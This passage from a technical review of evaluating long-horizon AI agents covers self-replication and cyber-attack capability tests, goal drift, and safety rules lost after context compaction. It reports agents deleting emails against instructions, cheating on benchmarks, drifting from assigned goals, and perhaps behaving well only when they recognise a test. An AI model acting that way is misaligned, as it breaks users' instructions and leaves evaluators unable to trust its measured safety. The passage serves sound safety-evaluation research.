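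The agent's chance of success also depends on where it can retry. Suppose replication consisted of four tasks and the agent passed each 6.7% of the time, the rate that gives a pass@10 score of 50%. It would pass all four on the first try in about one run in 50,000. If it could recognise each failure and try every task up to ten times before moving on, it would succeed about 6% of the time. The first figure is more relevant when a cloud provider blocks an account after one suspicious application, and the second when the agent can attack a practice server all day.

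Human help can remove a limit on what an agent can do. AISI notes that the identity check would be a significant barrier for agents "without human enablers". If a person passes the check for the agent, the next-weakest component sets the limit instead. An agent can also do the parts of a task that a person can't. AISI found that non-experts using AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for one biology procedure, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Tests of agents working alone can't measure this kind of help. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial, with 157 participants, of how access to AI affects what less skilled people can do in cybersecurity challenges.

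### Milestones and expert help

A developer who knows only that an agent's success rate is at most 5% can't tell whether the agent is nowhere near succeeding or one small improvement away. Google DeepMind tried to measure that distance in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Its tests of self-proliferation included setting up an email account, installing a model and creating a Bitcoin wallet. If an agent never completed a task, the researchers split the task into milestones, started the agent on each one from a standard checkpoint, and multiplied the success rates.

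If the agent failed a milestone in all ten attempts, an expert stepped in. At each step the agent proposed several actions, which the researchers sorted by how probable the model considered them. The expert took the first one that seemed likely to make progress. Taking the action in position i counted as

log₂(i(i + 1))

bits of help, and a total of B bits translated into an estimated success rate of 2⁻ᴮ. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk on this work, the speaker hoped that bits of help would change fairly smoothly as models improved, so that developers could plot them over time and predict when a capability would arrive. A pass/fail score stays at zero until it is too late to give any warning.

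However, the formula counts one bit of help even when the expert accepts the agent's first choice. If the expert does that at all 20 steps of a task, the estimated success rate is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, even though the agent might well have finished alone. Højmark and colleagues raised this objection in 2024. Adding trivial steps to an easy task makes it look as hard as a difficult one, so bits of help are useful at most for comparing agents on the same task. They can't set an upper limit on an agent's abilities, because the error makes a dangerous agent look safe.

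Milestones can be wrong in the same direction when agents skip or reorder steps, as they did in Højmark and colleagues' experiments. The milestones of the Bitcoin task follow the only sensible order, because a wallet has to exist before it can have an address. But in DeepMind's product-building task, an agent could do the second and third milestones in either order.

Human-written checkpoints can also make the estimate too high. When full runs had to pass every milestone in order, Højmark and colleagues' predictions still failed on one task. Agents passed its first milestone in only 7 of 100 runs, and all seven solutions looked poor. Starting the second milestone from a human solution gave an estimated success rate of 4.3% for the whole task, but full runs succeeded 1% of the time.

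A public version of DeepMind's tests, *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, keeps the full runs and the milestones but has dropped the expert mode because it was broken. By default, a person must approve every action, since the agent has access to the live web. This makes full runs safer, but each one takes up a person's time, and if that person blocks an action, the agent no longer does what it would have done alone.

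### A hint at each boundary

Even when no expert chooses the agent's actions, the instructions for a segment can supply part of the solution. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 40 "capture the flag" challenges from security competitions, in which a competitor finds a weakness in a practice system and uses it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Without guidance, none of the eight models solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The hardest challenge had taken the fastest team almost 25 hours.

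Zhang and colleagues therefore also split each challenge into a series of questions, the last of which asks for the flag. In one example, GPT-4o answered four of five questions correctly, missing only the second, which asked which file contained a certain flaw. The third question named the file, and GPT-4o went on to retrieve the flag.

An agent gets three scores on each challenge. Unguided performance is whether it gets the flag from the original challenge. Subtask-guided performance is whether it gets the flag after working through the questions, and GPT-4o scored 1 on this example. Subtask performance is the share of questions it answers correctly, here 4/5. The first two scores use the same final test, so comparing them shows the combined effect of the hints and the extra steps, since the agent gets a separate allowance of steps for each question.

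Multiplying an agent's success rates on the questions wouldn't give its unguided success rate. The agent learns from the questions what to look for and in what order, and working that out is often the hardest part of finding a weakness. The questions don't test this step because they supply the answer. If an agent would think to look for the flaw in only one run out of five, but answers every question correctly when asked, the product is 100% while the unguided rate is at most 20%.

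A guided test is still useful for setting an upper limit on what an agent can do alone. An agent that can't use a weakness after someone has pointed it out is unlikely to use it without that help. A guided success shows roughly what the agent could do for a person who already knows where to look.

### Full runs in simulated networks

AISI now runs some attacks from start to finish in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with vulnerabilities built in. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) explains that even expert-level challenges test skills in isolation, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

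Claude Mythos Preview passed 73% of AISI's isolated expert-level tasks and was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Earlier in the year, according to TechInformed, the International AI Safety Report 2026 had concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". A 30% success rate may not be reliable, but it can be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

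Isolated tasks soon became too easy to measure the strongest models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) covers six tasks estimated to take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed a token limit. Full runs of "The Last Ones" still left room for improvement, with a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3.

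Small differences in success rates per step can explain results like these. If all 32 steps were equally hard, an agent with a 96.3% success rate per step would complete the range 30% of the time, and one with a 98.4% rate would complete it 60% of the time. An evaluator would need hundreds of runs of each step to tell those two rates apart, whereas a full run compounds the difference over all 32 steps.

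However, ten full runs are too few to compare models precisely. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of isolated tasks, but had completed the network attack only twice in ten attempts, against three times for Mythos. A difference of one run is too small to show that isolated tasks rank models wrongly. Even a gap as large as the later one, 6 successes against 3, would arise by chance more than a third of the time if the models were equally good.

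A failed full run can also be weaker evidence than it seems. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which involves an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the run provided almost no evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. By May, the newer version, which has the same name, had completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts, so an upper limit based on the April failure would have been wrong within weeks.

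Component tests can help explain where a full run stops. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on isolated tasks but matched only the older Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges. On the range "The Last Ones", it kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that the record of steps can't show whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long attack going. Starting fresh runs from a checkpoint just before the stall would help distinguish between these two explanations.

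*CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that sells security evaluations, describes models that do well on single tasks but fail when they have to carry out several in sequence or repair their own errors. It concludes that testing single tasks underestimates risk. The failures it describes imply that such testing overestimates risk, since an evaluator who doesn't see them will think the agent more capable than it is. Testing single tasks underestimates risk when an agent fails a component but can work around it in the full task.

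The ranges are also simplified, with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that agents are now too capable for these simpler settings and that tests need people actively defending the network. Such tests are much harder and more expensive to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. Until evaluators run them, completing a range shows that an agent can take over a small, poorly defended network, and the range is still only a component test for attacks on well-defended ones.

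### Testing for general skills

An evaluator could test the general skills that any long task needs instead of dividing the dangerous task. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Brown, Du Toit and colleagues, 2025) proposed that persistence, dexterity and adaptability come before reliable work on long tasks. The researchers wrote programs that generate simple tests of these skills, then compared agents' scores with the same agents' results on the SWE-bench coding tasks.

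Scores on a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One test of about 10 steps also correlated strongly with many evaluations that take hundreds of steps. If these correlations hold up, a developer could get an early indication of long-task performance very cheaply and without running anything dangerous.

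The correlations don't show that adaptability makes agents succeed on long tasks. Newer and larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so two unrelated tests can rank them the same way. Picking the test with the highest correlation out of several also exaggerates that correlation, and a correlation from a handful of models is imprecise. With eight models, for example, an observed correlation of 0.95 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.74 to 0.99. Brown and colleagues' model predicted agents' SWE-bench scores correctly, but with large error bars, and they call the results preliminary.

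SWE-bench tasks are also short compared with a 20-hour network attack. A harder test would check whether the persistence or adaptability tests can distinguish between models that have similar scores on ordinary benchmarks but very different results on long tasks. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 would be a natural pair to compare, since they performed similarly on AISI's isolated tasks but only one of them stalled at step 11.

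## Can safe behaviour in short segments show that a long run is safe?

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a safety rule in each segment of a long run, for instance by deleting a file that its user told it to keep. If the segments are independent, its chance of at least one violation in 10,000 segments is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰,

or about 63%. Yet a test of 1,000 segments would turn up no violation nine times out of ten.

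Segments of one run are rarely independent, but the sum of their violation rates still limits the total:

P(at least one violation) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

If a run has 100 segments, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation, the upper limit on the chance of any violation in the run is 1%. For 10,000 segments the limit is 100%, which is uninformative, and the true chance could be as low as 0.01% if all the violations fall in the same few runs. As with the product baseline, the limit holds only if the evaluator measures each rate from the starting states that full runs produce. Every violation must also be visible within a single segment.

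Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, prove a lower limit on the risk. If an agent that has been safe so far always has at least an ε chance of a violation at the next opportunity, whatever it has done before, its chance of at least one violation over n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. This doesn't require independence either, but an average rate of ε isn't enough. If 1% of runs have a 1% chance of a violation in every segment and the rest have none, the average chance per segment starts at 1 in 10,000, but no more than 1% of runs will ever contain a violation.

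### How many clean trials are enough?

A developer who wants to hold the risk of a violation to 1% over 1,000 segments needs an average violation rate of at most 1 in 100,000 per segment. When N independent trials contain no violation, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/N, so the developer needs about 300,000 trials without a violation, or 300 of each segment. If one trial contains a violation, the developer needs about 474,000 trials to support the same claim.

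Testing in segments does little to reduce the amount of testing needed here. Three hundred clean full runs, which contain the same 300,000 segments, would also put the risk below 1%. In a full run, each segment starts from the right state, and the evaluator can inspect the whole record for harm that builds up across segments. Separate segments may still be cheaper and faster to test.

Both counts assume that the grader catches every violation. If it misses half of them, 300,000 clean trials support a limit of only 2%.

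Extrapolation can reduce the number of trials needed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each query is to produce a given behaviour, such as help with making a dangerous chemical. The highest probability they observe grows predictably with the number of queries, and their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. But these forecasts don't cover a longer run in which the agent's earlier work changes what it faces later.

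A longer interaction can be more dangerous overall even if no part of it is riskier than the rest. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same 180 scenarios with a limit of four turns and then ten, against an attacker that adapted to the agent's replies. In the scenarios about long-horizon instability, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. A constant chance per turn would have raised it to about 92%, so the increase is no sign that later turns are more dangerous. (A mixture of easy and hard scenarios could hide such an effect.)

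### Drift from the assigned goal

An agent may start a run pursuing its assigned goal and gradually move towards another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested for this by putting agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, set a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Over 30 trading quarters, the agent received emails and news articles that favoured the opposite goal, such as maximising profit.

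The drift score measures how much smaller a share of its budget the agent invests in line with its goal under pressure than in a run without pressure. All four models, released in 2024, drifted. When the goal was profit and the prompt simply stated it, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. Telling the agent to pursue only that goal nearly eliminated the drift.

Drift returned when the agent had to pursue a temporary goal first, such as building up the fund before cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters on the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones. An evaluator who started the second phase with an empty portfolio and no history would have missed this.

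Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the first phase with one long message repeating a single token, drift was mostly much lower, so length alone doesn't explain it. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift rose as they replaced more replies. They take this as suggestive evidence that agents copy patterns in their history. But an agent that copies random text can't buy any stocks and gets the maximum drift score, so a high score in this test could reflect either a changed goal or a general breakdown.

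Newer models drift less under this pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 30-quarter test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift except in GPT-4o mini. But when each model took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several that had kept to the goal in their own runs continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

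Some of this drift may come from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when explicitly instructed to use the whole budget, including stocks already held, for the goal. The effect of an inherited history was quite different in a second setting, where agents decided the order in which to treat emergency room patients, so the size of the effect in one kind of task can't be assumed to hold in another.

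Agents seem to keep to their goal well in ordinary work, when nobody is pushing them away from it. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents built browser games over several hours, with about a thousand model calls and several compactions per game. A language model reviewed a sample of actions from each quarter of a run and judged that 96% to 100% of them still served the task. On the largest games, Kimi K3's figure was lowest in the first quarter, at 84.5%, and rose to 96.2% by the last.

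The few real departures mostly broke rules about how to work, such as starting to code when asked only to plan. Excluding those raises Kimi K3's overall figure from 96.1% to 99.3%. These results are reassuring about gradual drift, but a sample of actions can easily miss a single harmful one in a run of a thousand calls.

### Safety rules that stop having an effect

An agent can keep pursuing its goal but stop following a rule about how to pursue it. Shen and colleagues tested this with 103 scenarios in which a user gives a task and a safety rule, talks about other things, and then asks the agent to resume the task. For example, the user asks the agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email. The researchers varied the length of the unrelated conversation and whether the user repeated the rule when asking the agent to resume. The table shows how often agents completed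 the task but broke the rule.

| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |

The long histories had only about 6,000 tokens, and the agent could still read the rule. An evaluator who writes a checkpoint for the resumed task would probably include the rule in the instructions, and so would measure GPT-5.5's rate as 1%. Adding the rates for ten such tasks would give an upper bound of 10% on the risk. But if the user never repeats the rule and the tasks are independent, the actual risk is 73%.

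Compaction can remove the rule altogether. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. When its history reached 100,000 tokens, the control program summarised the history and a scripted user told the agent to continue. The agent then deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

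The summary had left out the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 in which the agent deleted emails. When the user restated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so the missing instruction doesn't fully explain the deletions. In one session the researchers describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

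Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found the same pattern with seven models and nine tasks. In one task, a company rule forbids email to outside addresses, and after some unrelated work the user asks the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer. No model broke a rule that was still in its full history, in 189 episodes. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30%. On the five models where a judge checked the summaries, agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but broke 38% of those it had dropped. (These figures include episodes in which an attacker tried to get the rule removed.)

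The failure came mainly from the summary, not the agent reading it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of episodes when working from its own summaries and in 53% when working from DeepSeek's. Compaction also raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms by only 6. An agent that no longer has the rule about outside email has no reason to refuse the request, but it may still refuse to reveal someone's social security number.

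Chen's 30% figure depends on very short summaries. Raising their limit from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%. But a long run may go through many compactions, and violations rose to 78% after four. A segment that ends before the first compaction would not reveal these effects.

Evidence from longer and more realistic work is mixed. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out 2.73 rules on average, and Claude Opus 4.6's left out 0.51. But the agents that cheated had begun before their first summary, so the lost rules can't explain why they started. An agent that is already cheating may also be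 less likely to include the rule it is breaking in its summary.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which summaries kept 81% of the users' constraints. When Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into long artificial histories, summaries kept only 17% on average. The artificial histories don't fully explain the difference, because summaries kept at most 28.6% of the constraints that Wang and colleagues found in real coding records. Salle and colleagues' use of better summarising models may account for much of it.

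In the real sessions, summaries lost 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can recover requirements about what to build from its own files, but a prohibition often exists only in the conversation. A test of task success may therefore not reveal the loss.

The remedies that worked kept the rules outside the summary. Wang and colleagues had a separate program extract the constraints and attach them to each summary, which preserved over 90% of them. Chen restored the rule word for word after each compaction, which added about 47 tokens, and saw no violations in 189 episodes. Shen and colleagues restored the relevant rule when a task resumed and checked each proposed action against the rule before the action took effect. With this method, GPT-5.5 had no violations in 515 runs.

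These are large improvements, but they don't show that violations are rare enough for a long run to be safe. Zero violations in 189 independent episodes is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.6%. The 515 runs come from only 103 scenarios, so they support an upper limit on the true rate of between 0.6% and 2.9%, depending on how similar repeated runs of the same scenario are.

### Actions that are harmless singly and harmful together

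Suppose that during the second of its four repairs, the coding agent writes customer records to a log file to trace a bug. During the fourth, it publishes the log folder so that a colleague can see the test results. Both actions may be allowed, but together they leak the records. A safety check on each repair separately would find no violation, so the violation rates would add up to zero even though the run is unsafe.

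*Runaway Reaction* (2026) states the underlying logic as a theorem about skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users install to give an agent new abilities. If every sequence of actions that two skills make possible together is safe, then each skill is safe alone, because its own sequences are among them. But two skills that are each safe alone can still be unsafe together. A skill with three abilities allows 15 sequences that use no ability twice. Two such skills with no abilities in common allow 1,956, and testing each skill separately covers 30 of them.

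In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how often combinations like this occur. They searched the text and code of 1,520 skills from a public registry for eight abilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network, and defined ten dangerous combinations of these abilities. Individually, 651 of the skills contained none of the dangerous combinations, but 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills contained at least one.

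The researchers estimate that only 18.2% of these warnings pointed to real risks, based on a review of 200 warnings by two language models and a person. With a further assumption about how warnings overlap, about 4% of all pairs would be risky, or around 8,600 pairs in one registry. A check of individual skills would pass these pairs.

Whether harm follows depends on the agent's model. When asked to download and run a suspicious program, Claude Haiku 4.5 made a harmful tool call in all 39 trials, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. The experiment shows that the separate checks miss dangerous abilities, and that the model's refusal may be the only remaining protection. It doesn't show that combining skills makes a model more willing to do harm, because in a control experiment the agent complied most often with no skills installed, in 17 of 18 trials.

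*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) provides some evidence that installed skills can weaken that protection. Of 151 runs in which agents responded safely to harmful requests without skills, 50 became unsafe when the researchers added useful, harmless skills. In 24 of the 50, the agent broke a policy without completing the harmful task, so a test of only the final result would have missed the violation. Some of the 50 changes may be due to chance, because an agent that refuses once won't necessarily refuse the next time.

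### Responsibility lost between agents

A similar gap appears when several agents divide the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager split a programming task into eight parts, one for each coder. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

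The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught. With Claude Mythos Preview, teams scored 59 percentage points lower than single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The second task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So good results from a single agent would have been a poor guide to how a team would do, and a team's good results on one task would have been a poor guide to how a team would do on the other.

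The records of the sepsis runs suggest that agents in teams kept to their own parts. They tested the complete program less often than single agents did, less often discovered that it missed patients, and less often tried to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

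That adjustment doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. A language model identified the behaviours from the records, and it had to support each finding with a quotation. But it also had each run's final score, which may have influenced its findings. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat and having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any part of the code. Each change helped less consistently alone. With both, teams matched or nearly matched single agents in most cases, but with Opus 4.6 they still scored 8 points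 lower on the recommender.

The researchers also tested teams that wrote consulting proposals. Opus 4.1 had a clear gap on this task, and an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's. All of these experiments used Claude models. The programming tasks also forced a choice between safety and cost, so the gaps may be smaller when the two don't conflict.

Testing each segment for safety can fail in the same way as these teams. If each test covers only one part of the work, the tests may miss what the parts do together.

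### Histories the agent didn't write

An invented history can change how the agent behaves in a late segment. It may show the agent that it is being tested, as the simulated environment did for some models in AISI's replication tests. The agent might notice that the earlier messages don't sound like its own, that the dates don't match the files, or that a tempting opportunity for harm appears suspiciously soon.

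Suppose an agent recognises 90% of trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 30,000 of 300,000 clean trials are informative, and the limit on the risk over 1,000 segments rises from 1% to 10%. Recognising a test can also make the agent look less safe than it is, if it decides that nothing is at stake and breaks a rule it would follow in real use. The evaluator usually can't tell from the results alone which has happened.

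An agent may behave differently when it continues a history it didn't write, even if it suspects nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in its own runs of the goal-switching test, but sometimes did when Arike and colleagues had it continue a run by GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued one of Sonnet's runs. These differences were usually not statistically significant, but Menon and colleagues' later tests of agents taking over runs suggest the same effect. A history from a weaker agent can make a safe agent look unsafe, and a history written by a careful person can make an unsafe agent look safe.

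An agent's own history can still be unrealistic if the evaluator edits it. Menon and colleagues let agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the system prompt so that the goal was to cut emissions. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal. In the edited histories, the agents had worked against their instructions from the start, which wouldn't happen in a normal run.

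### Restarting from real records

Evaluators can avoid inventing a history by restarting from records of real use. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions, mostly of software work, donated by 29 people. The longest has 9,643 agent steps. The researchers copy a session at a chosen point, ask the model a question in the copy, and then discard the copy so that the question can't affect later tests. For comparison, they ask the same question after meaningless text of the same length.

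One of the questions is about the model's favourite programming language. Models tended to say they have no preferences after the meaningless text, but were more likely to name a language after a real session. On a four-point scale of how much a reply sounds like the usual assistant, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after one of the sessions. The change was already present at the earliest point tested and didn't grow steadily, and compaction didn't reliably remove it. Text from unrelated or shuffled sessions had a similar effect, so the particular history didn't cause the change.

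This shows that filler text is a poor substitute for a real history, but a change of tone isn't a safety violation. In the same study, real histories made models worse at following an output format in ordinary chat but better at making the right tool calls when continuing the same task. Neither result measures whether a model would take an unsafe action, such as deleting a file without permission.

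To test for that kind of harm, the evaluator needs the conversation and also has to restore or simulate the files, databases and websites as they were. Doing so brings back the clues that reveal a test, and removing personal details from the records can add more clues. Ding and colleagues largely avoid this problem by asking questions unrelated to the task. Salle and colleagues avoid it by checking whether a rule survived in the summary, not whether the agent later broke it.

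A real record is also specific to the agent that produced it. Most of the 23 models in the *ContextEcho* comparison read a session that another model had written, and a new model would make different choices and reach different states. Records from a model's own use are a better match, but they exist only after people have started using the model, which is too late to help decide whether to release it.

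There are also too few donated records to rule out rare harm. Restarting each of the 57 sessions at 12 points would give 684 trials. If the trials were independent and none showed a violation, the violation rate could still be as high as 0.4%. If trials from the same session always gave the same result, the rate could be as high as 5%.

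## How should an evaluation built from segments be designed and checked?

An evaluator who already knows how the full runs turned out can often find one way of combining the segments that matches them and another that doesn't, as with GPT-5.5's results on Jin and colleagues' bug chains. Peng and colleagues propose a protocol that settles such choices in advance. For the coding agent with four repairs, an evaluator following it would take eight steps:

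1. Declare the four segments, the test for each, which repairs depend on which, the tools, and what the agent may do after a failure.
2. Define the checkpoints, including the files, the visible history, what the instructions reveal, and what to do when the agent's fix is valid but differs from the reference solution.
3. Match the budgets. Where possible, test the segments both with equal limits and with a combined limit equal to the full run's.
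4. Run the segments and report the successes and attempts for each, with a rule fixed beforehand for rates at or near zero.
5. Choose the model. Multiplication suits a single fixed route, and a transition model suits a task with branches, retries or recovery.
6. Write down the prediction, do the full runs, and then test targeted changes, such as clearing the history, repairing the files or adding stronger checks.
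7. Repeat the analysis with other reasonable divisions and checkpoints.
8. Audit the benchmark by reporting which tasks were left out and why, and by checking whether the agent could have seen the answers.

Each change in step 6 needs its own prediction. If the evaluator clears the history at every boundary in the full runs, the matching segments should start with a cleared history too.

Step 7 can be as simple as merging two segments. Suppose the evaluator joins the second and third repairs, and the agent, starting from one checkpoint, completes both 50% of the time, whereas multiplying their separate pass rates gives 64%. The prediction for the whole task then falls from 41% to 32%. If full runs succeed 10% of the time, the horizon residual (the logarithm of predicted over observed success) falls from 1.41 to 1.16. Both values are positive, so the evaluator can report that full runs do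 worse than predicted, with a residual between 1.16 and 1.41. The drop also suggests that part of the shortfall arises between the second and third repairs.

A poor division of a task into segments distorts every number calculated from it. Peng and colleagues want experts in the field to write or review the division. They accept help from a language model if the evaluator runs each segment's test against a known correct answer.

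### Has anyone followed the whole protocol?

Peng and colleagues checked nine earlier studies. Three measured matching segments, one of those three partly combined the results into a prediction, and none tried a second protocol to see whether the conclusion changed. Their table leaves out the 2024 experiments by Højmark and colleagues, who combined segment results into a prediction and compared it with full runs. Wan and colleagues made the same comparison in August 2026, but didn't change the history or the checkpoints to find out why the prediction and the full runs differed.

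*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) is the closest later study. It uses 280 chains of 20 requests, built from the histories of 140 Python projects. Ten models worked through each chain eight times. Each model started a new conversation for every request and built on the code it had left from the previous one. The researchers also gave agents the same later requests on three other starting points: the developers' code, the agent's own code after it had passed every test, and code with a mistake that the agent hadn't noticed. When they told the agent after each failed request that verification had failed and allowed one repair, the share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%.

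That covers most of the protocol, but they don't use separate segments to predict the full runs in advance in any of their experimental settings, and they divide every chain in the same way. They compound the failure rate per request over 20 requests, and the result matches the share of chains with no error along the way. But those failure rates come from the chains themselves, so the match isn't a successful forecast.

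Other recent studies cover smaller parts. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) preregistered four experiments to test whether adding later steps to a task changes how hard the first steps are. Two open reasoning models attempted the same problems at two lengths, and in all four experiments they were less accurate on the shared first steps in the longer version. Much of the drop seems to come from the longer lists in the prompt. A short test of the first segment could therefore overestimate success even before the agent has made any mistakes. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) compares predicted with measured success under controlled changes, but only for simple controllers. *HospitalBench* (2026) describes a planned control that runs robot sub-tasks alone as well as in the full chain, but has no data from it yet.

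### Choosing the checkpoints

The right checkpoint depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

| Checkpoint | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical state, from a reference solution | Can the agent do this segment when everything before it is right? | How often the agent's own work leads to such a state |
| The agent's own state, with its faults repaired | How much do those faults cost, compared with the unrepaired state? | How often the agent would succeed without the repair |
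| The agent's own state, unchanged | How often will the agent pass this segment in full runs that reach it? | Why it fails when it does |

Comparing two versions of an agent only from canonical checkpoints can badly mislead a developer. In *Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), further training raised a robot's success rate at inserting an object from 45.7% to 92.2% when it started from an ideal state. The robot then completed each phase of the task more than 91% of the time from such states, but it completed the whole task only 54.5% of the time, compared with 54.9% without the training. When the training also rewarded the robot for ending each phase in a state that suited the next one, whole-task success rose to 85.6%.

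Cuadron and Gupta found a much smaller difference between canonical code and an agent's own code when the agent's code had passed its tests. Claude Fable 5 completed the next request 95.1% of the time on the developers' code and 92.8% on its own. Even that difference grows over 20 requests, where the rates compound to 37% and 22%. Both figures are probably too low, because they multiply averages over requests of unequal difficulty. In full runs, Fable 5 completed 38% of chains without an error and left 52% in a fully correct final state, so the evaluator also has to decide which of these outcomes the estimate should predict.

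The gap between those two full-run figures comes from mistakes that Fable 5 made and later corrected. Predicting the final state therefore requires checkpoints that contain mistakes as well as clean ones. Fable 5's success rate on the next request was 93.3% when no earlier request had failed, 88.2% after one failure and 81.0% after three or more.

Agents can differ greatly in how well they cope with faulty starting states. In *SWE-Residual*, where agents inherit another agent's unsuccessful work, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 68.9% of one set of coding tasks from a clean start and 15.4% from the faulty work. Qwen-3.8-Flash solved 51.1% from a clean start and 30.6% from the faulty work, so the ranking reversed. In most failed attempts, the agents finished with exactly the same tests failing as when they began, although they usually passed those tests from a clean start. None of the agents discarded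 the inherited work and started again.

These states are unsuitable for an ordinary stitched estimate because they all come from failed attempts, usually by a different model. Predicting full runs requires states from the agent's own runs, as in multilevel splitting, but these are slow to collect. A reasonable compromise is to use canonical checkpoints for frequent testing during development and occasionally check them against states from the agent's own runs.

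### What revealing a segment's goal gives away

A small hint in a checkpoint can remove the hard part of a task. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave small models workflows of up to 16 operations on tables. At each step, the model saw all the tables made so far and chose between two operations. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on four-step workflows, completed none of 20 workflows with 16 steps. When the evaluator showed the contents of only the tables needed for the next correct operation, the same model completed 18.

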